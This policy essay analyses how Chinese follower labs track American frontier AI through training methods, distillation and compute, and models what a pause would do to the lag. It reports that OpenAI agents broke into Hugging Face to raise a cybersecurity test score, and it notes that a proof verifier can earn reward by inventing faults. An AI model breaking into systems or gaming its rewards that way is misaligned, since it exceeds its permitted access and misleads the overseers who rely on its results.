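### Better reasoning or cheaper reasoning?

DAPO has the best claim to raising the ceiling, meaning the best reasoning a lab can get from a given base model. It took the same Qwen model from 30% to 50%. GSPO raises it indirectly by preventing training runs from collapsing, so they can continue for longer. MiniMax's main evidence for CISPO is that it learns faster, which lowers the cost of training, although keeping words like "Wait" in the training updates could also let a model learn habits that it would otherwise lose. All three labs tested accuracy rather than pass@k with many attempts, so their results don't show whether these methods let a model solve problems that its base model couldn't.

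Latent, sparse and linear attention only lower costs, but a lab with a fixed number of chips can use the savings for more training and longer reasoning. DeepSeek aimed to keep V3.2's scores level with its predecessor's while making long texts cheaper to process, and it succeeded. Its post-training budget rose from about 5% of the pre-training cost for R1 to more than 10% for V3.2. It also trained a version, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty on output length. V3.2-Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and, by DeepSeek's account, matched Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro at reasoning. Cheaper attention was only part of the reason, because DeepSeek had also trained it on new data for mathematical proofs.

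By September 2026, DeepSeek no longer credited new algorithms for its progress in training after the base stage. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* states that this training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that every substantive change was in the data, mainly automated ways of producing tasks and training environments. Another developer's outputs could most easily enter training through the data, and the July exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek took place two months before this model came out. The timing doesn't prove that the model was trained on any of Claude's text, but DeepSeek's published algorithms can't rule it out.

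### What American developers have adopted

Microsoft AI based much of its reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 on methods from follower labs. It credits DeepSeek for GRPO and for a reward that keeps a reasoning trace in one language. It credits *DAPO* for weighting every token equally, and both *DAPO* and Mistral for setting the upper and lower clipping limits separately.

Microsoft also took a less obvious technique from DeepSeek-V3.2. When a model writes an attempt, the software usually excludes the least likely tokens at each step. If training doesn't exclude the same tokens, its probabilities no longer match the ones used to write the attempt. Microsoft's runs went wrong within a few steps until it excluded those tokens in training too.

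Microsoft was more selective about architecture. It took its attention pattern from Google's Gemma 3 and part of its mixture-of-experts design from Nvidia, and used neither latent nor sparse attention. Microsoft is itself a follower, so its choices don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use these methods.

Some American companies build products on Chinese models. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen and that more Silicon Valley start-ups are choosing Chinese open models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported in July that prominent American developers were also building on Chinese models. Their adoption shows that the models are useful and cheap, but a company can use Qwen without learning anything from how Alibaba trained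 it.

### First published or first discovered?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their best models. OpenAI may have found something like DAPO's changes while training o1, and nobody outside the company would know. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, which, if true, suggests that leading labs can work out a lot without publishing it. Labs often arrive at the same idea separately even in published work. *What Broke & Why* reports that three teams independently settled on three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer.

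Who was first matters less for whether followers depend on frontier models' outputs. Even if OpenAI had already solved the clipping problem in secret, querying o1 wouldn't have helped ByteDance, which still had to solve it again unless it learned the answer through gossip or from a new employee. Followers now also get research help from frontier models, but that probably can't explain latent attention or DAPO, because the models of 2024 and early 2025 were much weaker at research.

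But followers often refined ideas that came from elsewhere. GRPO is a simplification of PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, and the reasoning model itself came from OpenAI. DeepSeek also credits outside researchers for parts of V4, including the Muon optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. Chinese labs have clearly shown that they can find out why a training run fails and redesign a resource-intensive part of a model. But none of these methods is as large a step as o1, and they don't show that a follower would have invented reasoning models if OpenAI hadn't.

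### Can labs with less compute out-innovate richer ones?

Epoch AI doubts that follower labs can originate major methods. Research on algorithms takes a lot of compute, because a lab has to test whether an idea still works in larger models. The leading labs also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute.

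A follower's discovery also narrows the gap only until the leader adopts it. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, and the follower finds a way to halve the compute that training needs. The follower's effective disadvantage falls to fivefold, then returns to tenfold when the leader adopts the method. Followers publish so much that the leader may adopt it quickly. Zhipu released GLM-5 with DeepSeek's sparse attention within about five months of when DeepSeek first tested the method.

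The usual reply is that scarcity forces labs to be inventive. Chan argues that Chinese labs have had to find savings in algorithms and engineering because they can't get enough chips, and that distillation doesn't fully explain their progress. American labs work on efficiency too, but he thinks it is much more central to Chinese research. Epoch AI partly agrees that a lab short of compute has more reason to try an unusual design that could save a lot, since a leader with training runs many times larger loses more if the design fails.

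The methods fit this explanation of why followers are good at efficiency, since most of them save computation or get more out of each attempt. But the explanation doesn't show that followers will find the next reasoning breakthrough first. Small trials can also mislead. Microsoft AI warns that the benefits of a new design often shrink as the compute budget grows, and the published comparisons of DAPO, CISPO and GSPO all used models of about 30 billion parameters.

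In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which presented sparse attention, DeepSeek wrote that the gap between open models and the leading closed ones appeared to be widening. It attributed this to inefficient attention, too little compute for post-training, and weak agentic skills. In *DeepSeek-V4*, after further efficiency improvements, it estimated that its model's reasoning trailed the frontier by three to six months.

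## Have followers matched models they could not query?

DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. We would see a lag like this whether followers depended entirely on the leaders' outputs or started later and then advanced at the same speed on their own.

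A little algebra shows the problem. Suppose the leader's ability grows by $g$ points a year. The follower gains $r$ points a year from its own work, plus $k$ points a year for every point it is behind, since a bigger gap leaves more to copy. The gap stops changing once the follower is moving as fast as the leader, and the lag in years is then

$$\text{lag}=\frac{1}{k}\Big(1-\frac{r}{g}\Big)$$

A follower that makes no progress of its own ($r=0$) but copies quickly ($k=3$) lags the leader by four months. So does a follower that makes 90% of the leader's progress by itself ($r=0.9$) and copies slowly ($k=0.3$). The two would fare very differently if the leader's outputs disappeared, but until then their lags are the same.

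Changes in the lag are hard to interpret too. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by checking when Chinese models' scores began rising unusually fast. Their scores have risen faster than American models' since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 considers this a weak estimate, because catching up is easier than leading, labs can train for the kinds of tasks in popular tests, and the comparison selected the two Chinese labs whose scores were rising fastest.

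Cases where a leading lab hid a model's reasoning or withheld the model are more informative, because followers had less to copy.

### o1's hidden traces

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek demonstrated an early version of R1 ten weeks later and released R1 on 20 January 2025. Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5 the same week and reported that it scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, within two points of o1.

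*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured such lags for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each release, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored at least as well. For R1, that day was 130 days earlier, when o1-preview came out.

By then, other labs could learn a good deal about o1. Anyone could pay for its final answers. OpenAI's announcement had included several complete reasoning traces, which showed what long, self-correcting reasoning looked like. OpenAI had also said that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning and improved with more training and more time to think. It later accused DeepSeek of also extracting hidden traces.

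DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best evidence that none of this text was essential, because it learned without example traces. Kimi k1.5 is weaker evidence, because Moonshot first trained it on a small set of traces obtained through prompting. Knowing that the approach worked probably helped both labs more than the text did.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Rival labs could not query either model. That November, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 and reported that the model had also solved five of the six.

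The Olympiad requires full proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1-Zero's training. For DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek had human experts grade proofs written by one of its own models, then used the grades to train a verifier, a model that looks for faults in a proof. It also checked whether the faults were real, since a verifier can earn a good score by inventing them. DeepSeek then trained the proof-writing model with the verifier's grades as its reward, and rewarded it for judging its own proofs honestly.

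OpenAI and Google had each published their model's proofs, but these were far too few to train on. Related models were a more useful source. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public, and two outside researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, soon reported that it could also solve five of the problems if a program made it repeatedly check and revise its work. In August, Google also began selling a faster, weaker version of its gold-medal system. DeepSeek could therefore have collected good proofs from a public model, though the method it describes didn't need them.

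The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek, because the American models worked on the problems when they were new, whereas solutions had been online for months when DeepSeek tested its model. This is still the clearest case of a follower matching a model it couldn't query, but it is a narrow one, because mathematics is where reinforcement learning has worked best.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. By June, several companies had claimed to match it. *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026) reports such claims from a Chinese firm and from Sakana AI in Tokyo about their cybersecurity models. *Szybko poszło. Chiny ponoć już mają AI porównywalną w niektórych scenariuszach* (PC Format, 2026) reports that researchers found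 Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with the right prompting, did about as well as Mythos on selected bug-finding tasks but was weaker than the newest American models in general use. Z.ai's chief executive evidently didn't think it had caught up. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he told Elon Musk GLM would reach "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027.

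In July, a joint preliminary assessment by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the top American models at hacking. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). CAISI cautions that K3's result is less certain than the others because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. With so few tasks, chance could move a score by about 14 points either way, which is much less than the 44-point gap.

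According to The Decoder, this weakness supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude. Anthropic's safeguards make examples of hacking hard to collect, so K3 could be weak at hacking because it learned from what public American models readily provide. But it could also be weak because Moonshot put little effort into hacking. The British institute had also found other Chinese models much closer to American models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier.

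*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its next model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before release. A low score could therefore reflect the company's caution as much as its inability, so this model can't settle whether followers have matched models they could not query.

General ability is easier to compare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161 (range 158 to 166) from Anthropic's own figures and K3 at about 155.5 from early results, so K3 hadn't matched Mythos Preview.

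K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October, may have passed Mythos Preview in general ability about six and a half months after Mythos Preview was announced. On the scale that Raschka used, the first public American model to reach K3.1 Pro's score was Claude Fable 5.1, so K3.1 Pro was ahead of the earlier Fable 5. scaling01 estimated that Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally capable. This inference relies on two different indexes and an estimate with a wide range, so it could easily be wrong.

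Even a firm match wouldn't show that Moonshot had managed it without querying a similar model. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale on 9 June, and scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with more safety training. From then on, followers could query a closely related model. Anthropic had withheld this level of ability for only nine weeks, less than the usual lag, so we wouldn't expect anyone to have matched it in that time.

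### When access got harder

From 12 June to 1 July 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Those 19 days were too short to show whether losing access slows followers. K3 came out 15 days after the models returned, but a lab needs months to build a model of that size, so most of the work must have come before the withdrawal. Anthropic's older models also stayed available.

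Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation may turn out to be a better test. The Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a lull in Chinese models of more than two months after K3, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept releasing stronger models. Because the lull followed the new defences, many people took it as proof that Chinese labs had relied on distillation. 佘 points out that Chinese developers had released only smaller, cheaper "Flash" models since late July, which made the lull look worse.

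K3.1 Pro then ended the lull, and 佘 calls it the most direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot AI says K3's gains came mainly from its architecture. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with far more computing power used for training after the base stage, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

A lab can evidently keep improving for a few months after copying gets harder. But Anthropic says Moonshot had collected text from Claude before the defences tightened, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on that text. A model trained mostly on data gathered after the defences tightened would be a stronger test.

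### How far behind are followers now?

Here are the main measurements of the lag in time:

| Measured by | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | ECI | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | open-weight models since January 2026 | ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's set of benchmarks | about 8 months |
| British AI Security Institute, reported by Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
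| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

Estimates for K3 alone put it one and a half, three or five months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3's release shocked American policymakers, who had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. None of these measures puts a follower ahead overall.

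Some of the spread comes from which dates are used to measure the lag. K3.1 Pro was 53 days behind when Moonshot announced it in October and 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had appeared. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release and then drops, so two correct measurements taken a month apart can differ.

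The scores are uncertain as well. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, an ECI of 151.6. That is between the scores of GPT-5, from August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, from that November, which puts K2.6 five to eight months behind. But its uncertainty range, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. The average lag over many models is much more reliable than the lag of any one model.

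### Why the tests disagree

Revisions to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index quadrupled K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader, with no change to the model. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave it 55 points on the old version, three behind the leader. On the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 46, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

One reason is that the size of a gap depends on how hard the test is. The ECI allows for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. scaling01 explains that each benchmark has a difficulty $D$, the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope $a$, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model of ability $C$ should then score

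$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

If the slope is 0.2, two models with abilities of 155 and 161 would score about 95% and 99% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140, and about 27% and 55% on one with a difficulty of 160. The same difference in ability produces a much larger gap in scores on the harder test. A revision that replaces easy tests with hard ones will therefore widen the gap in points even if the followers are no further behind in time.

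The comparison also depends on which subjects are tested. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none seriously tested mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Long tasks also seem to favor the leaders. According to Clark, the gap that the British institute found in hacking grew somewhat when a model had to carry out a long attack instead of a single step.

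Tuning to benchmarks is the explanation that most damages the followers' reputation. A lab can train a model on the public questions, or on many like them, until its scores overstate its ability in ordinary use. Private tests make this harder, and 60% of the new index depends on private questions or answers. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, says this was meant to reduce both contamination and training aimed at raising scores.

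Chinese models sometimes do well on private tests, though, where they should do especially badly if tuning were the main cause. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test of office work. FrontierCode 2.0, another private test, grades 132 programming tasks by whether the people who maintain the software would accept the change. 杨 reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28.0% and K3.1 Pro 25.5%, about the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 25.7%. But V4.1 Flash got only 32 points on the index as a whole, 26 behind the leader, so doing well on one private test is little evidence of doing well on other tests.

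The revision changed the tests' difficulty, subjects and secrecy at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the nine-point increase. Running old and new models on a public test and a private one of equal difficulty would separate tuning from the other causes.

By December, the gap on the new index had grown from 12 points to 18, according to the scores 祁 reported. It grew because a newer American model had raised the top score by seven points while K3.1 Pro had gained only one, not because of the revision. Raschka's figure of 93 days is from the same week and uses another index from the same company. The 18-point gap and the 93-day gap are compatible, because a follower that stays three months behind will trail by more and more points if the leader speeds up.

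Scores also don't show how much time, money and computation a model needed to get them. Artificial Analysis found that K3 took nearly an hour per task on AA-Briefcase and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the old index's tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. A follower can partly make up for a less able model by letting it think for longer, but with fewer chips it can't do this for as many users.

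All these measures compare public models, and a leader may have better ones in private. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, so counting from then instead of from its announcement would add six weeks to any follower's lag behind it. scaling01 thinks American labs also spend about a month longer on safety testing. Followers have unreleased models too, but if leaders hold theirs back for longer, the public record will make followers look closer than they are.

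## What would followers do if the leader paused?

OpenAI has already had to pause training more than once. In the summer of 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and Axios reported that the breach forced the company to pause training. According to Parrack, failed runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by a total of weeks to months. These interruptions are too short to show how followers would do without a leader, so we have to infer this from what they would lose.

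### Three ways to hold back

A leader can stop training stronger models but keep selling access to its best one, keep training but withhold its best models from outsiders, or stop training and withhold access. "The leader" here has to mean all the leading labs acting together, because a follower that loses access to Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini.

Followers would lose least if the leader stopped training but kept selling access to its existing models. They could still train on the best model's answers, have it grade their own model's attempts, and use it to write code and practice tasks. They would lose the next model, which could have shown them that some new ability is possible. Copying would also help less as they caught up, because their own models could produce more and more of what the leader's answers contain.

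If the leader withholds its models but keeps training, followers are left with the text they have already collected, any older models still on sale, and open models from other labs. They can also read papers, hire staff and react to announcements. Publishing a private model's test scores shows other labs what to aim for, so withholding works better if the leader also keeps its results secret.

If the leader does both, followers have just as little to copy, but the model they are trying to match stops improving. How soon they catch up then depends almost entirely on their own research.

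### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose the leader pauses and withholds its models. If a follower six months behind advances without the leader's outputs at a fraction $s$ of the leader's former pace, it closes $s$ months of the gap each month and catches up after $6/s$ months.

If the leader stops but keeps selling access, copying helps too. Suppose, as in the model of the lag in the previous section, that copying closes a fixed share $k$ of the remaining gap each month. If the lag was steady at six months before the pause, the follower's own work and its copying together matched the leader's pace, so $s + 6k = 1$. After the leader stops, the follower draws level in

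$$\frac{6\,\ln(1/s)}{1-s}$$

months. The last column of the table covers a leader that trains on at its former pace while followers can't query any model better than their own. It gives the leader's private lead after a year, $6 + 12(1-s)$, in months of progress at that pace.

| $s$ | Leader stops training, still sells access | Leader stops training and withholds | Leader trains on and withholds |
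|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | level after 6.7 months | level after 7.5 months | 8.4 months ahead |
| 0.5 | level after 8.3 months | level after 12 months | 12 months ahead |
| 0.3 | level after 10.3 months | level after 20 months | 14.4 months ahead |
| 0 | never quite level | never level | 18 months ahead |

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured $s$ and a single number can't describe a whole country's labs. But some patterns don't depend much on the exact values.

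Withholding models during a pause gains the leader almost ten months if $s$ is 0.3, but less than one month if $s$ is 0.8. Withholding them therefore helps most against followers that are weak on their own, and does little against those most likely to overtake the leader.

If the leader keeps selling, even a follower that can only copy ($s = 0$) would be about two months behind after half a year and less than one month behind after a year.

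Withholding can also make the leader look as if it is losing. A follower with $s$ at 0.3 would match the leader's last public model within 20 months, or within about ten if that model stayed on sale. The follower's models would then be as good as any that customers could buy, even though the leader's private lead would have grown. The leader would lose sales as a result, which would be hard for a company that relies on revenue to buy chips.

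### Stalling and slowing

The claim that followers would stall means that $s$ is zero or soon would be, while the claim that they would slow down means only that $s$ is less than one. Evidence that distillation saves a follower compute supports only the second claim. The difference matters because, at any value of $s$ above zero, followers would eventually catch up with a leader that paused indefinitely.

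The exact value of $s$ matters more for a temporary pause. If followers have no access to outputs, a leader that pauses for $T$ months loses $sT$ months of its lead. A three-month pause would shorten the lead by 2.4 months at $s = 0.8$ and by 0.9 months at $s = 0.3$, so a leader that started six months ahead would still be ahead in either case.

If the leader slows to a fraction $p$ of its former pace instead of stopping, the gap closes by only $s - p$ months each month. At half the leader's former pace, a follower with $s = 0.5$ would never gain on it, and one with $s = 0.8$ would take 20 months to catch up. Running at half pace for two years delays the leader's progress by one year, the same as stopping for a year, but it keeps the leader in front throughout for any $s$ below 0.75, rather than only below 0.5.

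### Why $s$ might fall near the frontier

A follower several months behind the leader knows that its goal is reachable, and often knows roughly how the leader reached it, so it can skip many experiments that the leader had to run. As it catches up, it loses that guidance and has to find out for itself which ideas fail. Harder abilities may also need larger training runs than it can afford.

If $s$ were 0.8 for the first half of a six-month gap and 0.3 for the second, the follower would need 3.75 months for the first half and 10 for the second, or almost 14 months in all. If $s$ shrank in proportion to the remaining gap, the follower would keep getting closer but never catch up. This is the most plausible version of the claim that followers would stall, because it allows for the real progress they have made on their own.

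But Chinese labs have already solved problems for which they had no published recipe, such as keeping reinforcement learning stable in large mixture-of-experts models, so $s$ would be unlikely to fall to zero without the leader's example. A long pause would also give the leader's ideas time to spread through papers, gossip and job changes, which would raise $s$ for a while.

### How much delay can the lead pay for?

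Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the lead. In his September essay, he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek coordination with authoritarian states. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He fears that if they slowed down more than that, China would pull ahead and could dominate them militarily.

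With a six-month lead, a complete one-year pause would stay within that limit only if $s$ were below 0.5, and a two-year pause only if it were below 0.25. Amodei isn't asking for a complete pause, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's answer to people who worry about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks for three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, to help restrain China. In the terms used here, he wants to lower $s$ from outside so that the leader can lower $p$ and still stay within the limit.

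Some critics think that even this concedes too much to China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win either by making the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. His evidence is mainly about open models, where he says China already leads, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months. But downloads don't measure how fast Alibaba could improve Qwen without American models to learn from, so they help little in estimating $s$.

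Bauschard has a different objection to the plan. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains what kind of lead matters. A month's lead on a benchmark changes little compared with the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from. If he's right, when a follower catches up on a general index matters less than whether it can use the new ability at scale. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it was running out of time and act while it still could.

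### Can the leader make its lead longer?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if the United States and its allies close the gaps in chip controls and stop distillation attacks, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 24-month lead, a complete pause could last four years before a follower with $s$ at 0.5 caught up, compared with one year with today's lead.

The forecast also implies a range for $s$. Suppose the lead was six months when Anthropic published this in May 2026, followers lost access at once, and the leader kept its former pace. About 20 months then remained until the start of 2028. To reach 12 months by then, the lead would have to grow by 0.3 months each month, so $s$ would be 0.7. To reach 24 months, it would have to grow by 0.9 months each month, so $s$ would be 0.1. Anthropic's range runs from followers that do almost none of the work themselves to followers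 that do most of it. The forecast also combines two policies, so even if the lead reached 24 months, we couldn't tell how much of the growth came from stopping distillation.

Lifland thinks no realistic lead is long enough to make the risk very small. He expects that would take many years of slowdown, because he doubts that we are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The arithmetic supports this, since a complete five-year pause would use up a six-month lead unless $s$ were below 0.1, and a 24-month lead unless it were below 0.4.

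So Lifland wants an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. Under this plan the lead has to last only through the negotiations, so the requirement on $s$ is much weaker than for a pause of many years.

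The terms of a deal also depend on how much each side needs the other. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an arrangement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. That threat is stronger if Chinese labs depend on American chips and models. Evidence of a low $s$ would therefore strengthen both the case for a deal and the case for doing without one.

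### Would a cut-off do much?

*America First* argues for acting without a global agreement. Such agreements are slow, and its author had used the World Trade Organization to show how badly they can work. If progress abroad depends on public American models, coordination between American labs alone might slow everyone much sooner than a global agreement would. *America First* adds that releasing new abilities more slowly needn't radically slow work inside the labs, so the United States could slow followers while preserving its lead.

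That last step supports withholding releases, which gives up much of what people want from a pause. If the leader keeps training in private, the public gets more time to adapt to each new release, but the labs' internal models become more dangerous at nearly the same rate as before. Amodei's proposed legislation covers internal use for this reason, and would let the government block frontier training as well as commercial releases. A slowdown that covered internal work would also slow the leader's efforts to extend its lead.

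On the other hand, there is a good case that cutting off access to frontier models' outputs would have little lasting effect on followers. They use text copied from those models mainly to start reinforcement learning, and they can use slower, more expensive substitutes without anyone's permission.

This argument is convincing for mathematics but less certain for long agentic tasks. A cut-off would hurt followers most on skills that first appeared in the withheld models, because nobody outside the leading lab would have examples of them.

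tilmanr and Schaeffer offer a more useful way to divide the question. They separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States. Ending distillation would leave the other American sources, such as smuggled chips and espionage, in place. So $s$ after a cut-off could be well above what China could manage with homegrown resources alone.

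### Compute

Estimates of the American advantage in total computing power vary, partly because they count different things at different times. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at roughly seven, and Parrack puts it at about nine. Anthropic cites a study projecting a ratio of about 11 if the United States tightens its restrictions.

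A ratio of nine makes research less than nine times as fast, because America's chips are spread over several leading labs and experiments don't all run well in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research something like 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. If so, the Chinese lab's $s$ is 1/1.9, or about 0.53, and it would take a little over 11 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped training and withheld its models.

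Parrack's two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. Halving the follower's chips would then reduce $s$ from 0.53 to about 0.37 and delay it by another five months. Cutting off the leader's outputs during a pause would delay the same follower by about three months. These estimates are rough, and losing the outputs could easily turn out to cause the longer delay. But a chip shortage has a more lasting effect, because it still slows the follower after it has caught up and the leader's outputs no longer help.

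CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that how many chips each country has matters less than whether China can gather enough for one lab to match the Americans. It judged that China could match the leading training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as they grew to 300,000 or 500,000. But it expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. Pooling chips could therefore raise the best Chinese lab's $s$ for a few years, but would leave fewer chips for the other Chinese labs.

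RAND points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A compute shortage limits how many approaches a country's labs can try and how many customers they can serve more than it limits their ability to train one strong model. Running fewer experiments would hurt a follower more near the frontier, where it has fewer results to imitate. Anthropic similarly argues that an advantage in chips compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms.

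The supply is also uncertain. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei to produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which would push $s$ down each year if Chinese labs had to rely on domestic chips. They don't have to yet, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This is possible because the law covers chip sales but not remote use. A pause could even raise $s$ if it left American chips idle and their owners rented them out.

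A leader loses the benefit of its compute if it stops research, but not if it slows down. On Parrack's figures, it could cut its research compute by about 70%, to the follower's level, and still move as fast as the follower, while using the freed compute for safety, security and serving customers. This is a strong argument for slowing down rather than stopping, although it assumes that nobody steals the leader's work. Parrack warns that China could eliminate much or all of the lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters or the methods behind it. A low $s$ doesn't protect against this, because theft would shorten the lag itself.

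### Data and training environments

If followers lost a source of training data, $s$ would probably fall for a while and then recover. Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs distill as a shortcut, to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. If they could no longer distill, they would have a reason to make that investment.

Suppose $s$ fell to 0.3 for six months while a lab built its own pipeline, then rose to 0.8. The lab would close 1.8 months of a six-month gap in the first six months and the other 4.2 months in a little over five more. It would catch up after about 11 months, compared with 7.5 if its pipeline had been ready from the start. The leader would gain less than four extra months from this delay and would face a more self-reliant rival afterwards.

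Training environments could help a follower for longer than copied answers, because reinforcement learning uses them throughout and needs harder ones as the model improves. Chinese labs buy some from American firms, and those sales could continue during a pause unless the government stopped them separately. A well-funded lab can also make its own, as Microsoft did for software repair. Losing the frontier model's judgement would hurt a follower more on skills that a program can't easily check.

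### AI that speeds up research

Using AI to do AI research could change $s$ more than anything else. Amodei says progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. If so, the labs with the best models also have the fastest research.

Outsiders find the evidence harder to judge. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), Lambert asked Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI what the published measurements show. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves its own successors.) Denain was most struck by a chart in which OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, doubled every month. He took this as some evidence that the researchers get a lot of value from Codex, though they may simply have switched from ChatGPT. He didn't think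 the published data were strong evidence that AI progress would soon become self-reinforcing.

The effect on $s$ depends on how the leader holds back:

- If the leader stops training but keeps selling, followers can use its best model as a researcher. This raises $s$ even if they never train on a word of its output.
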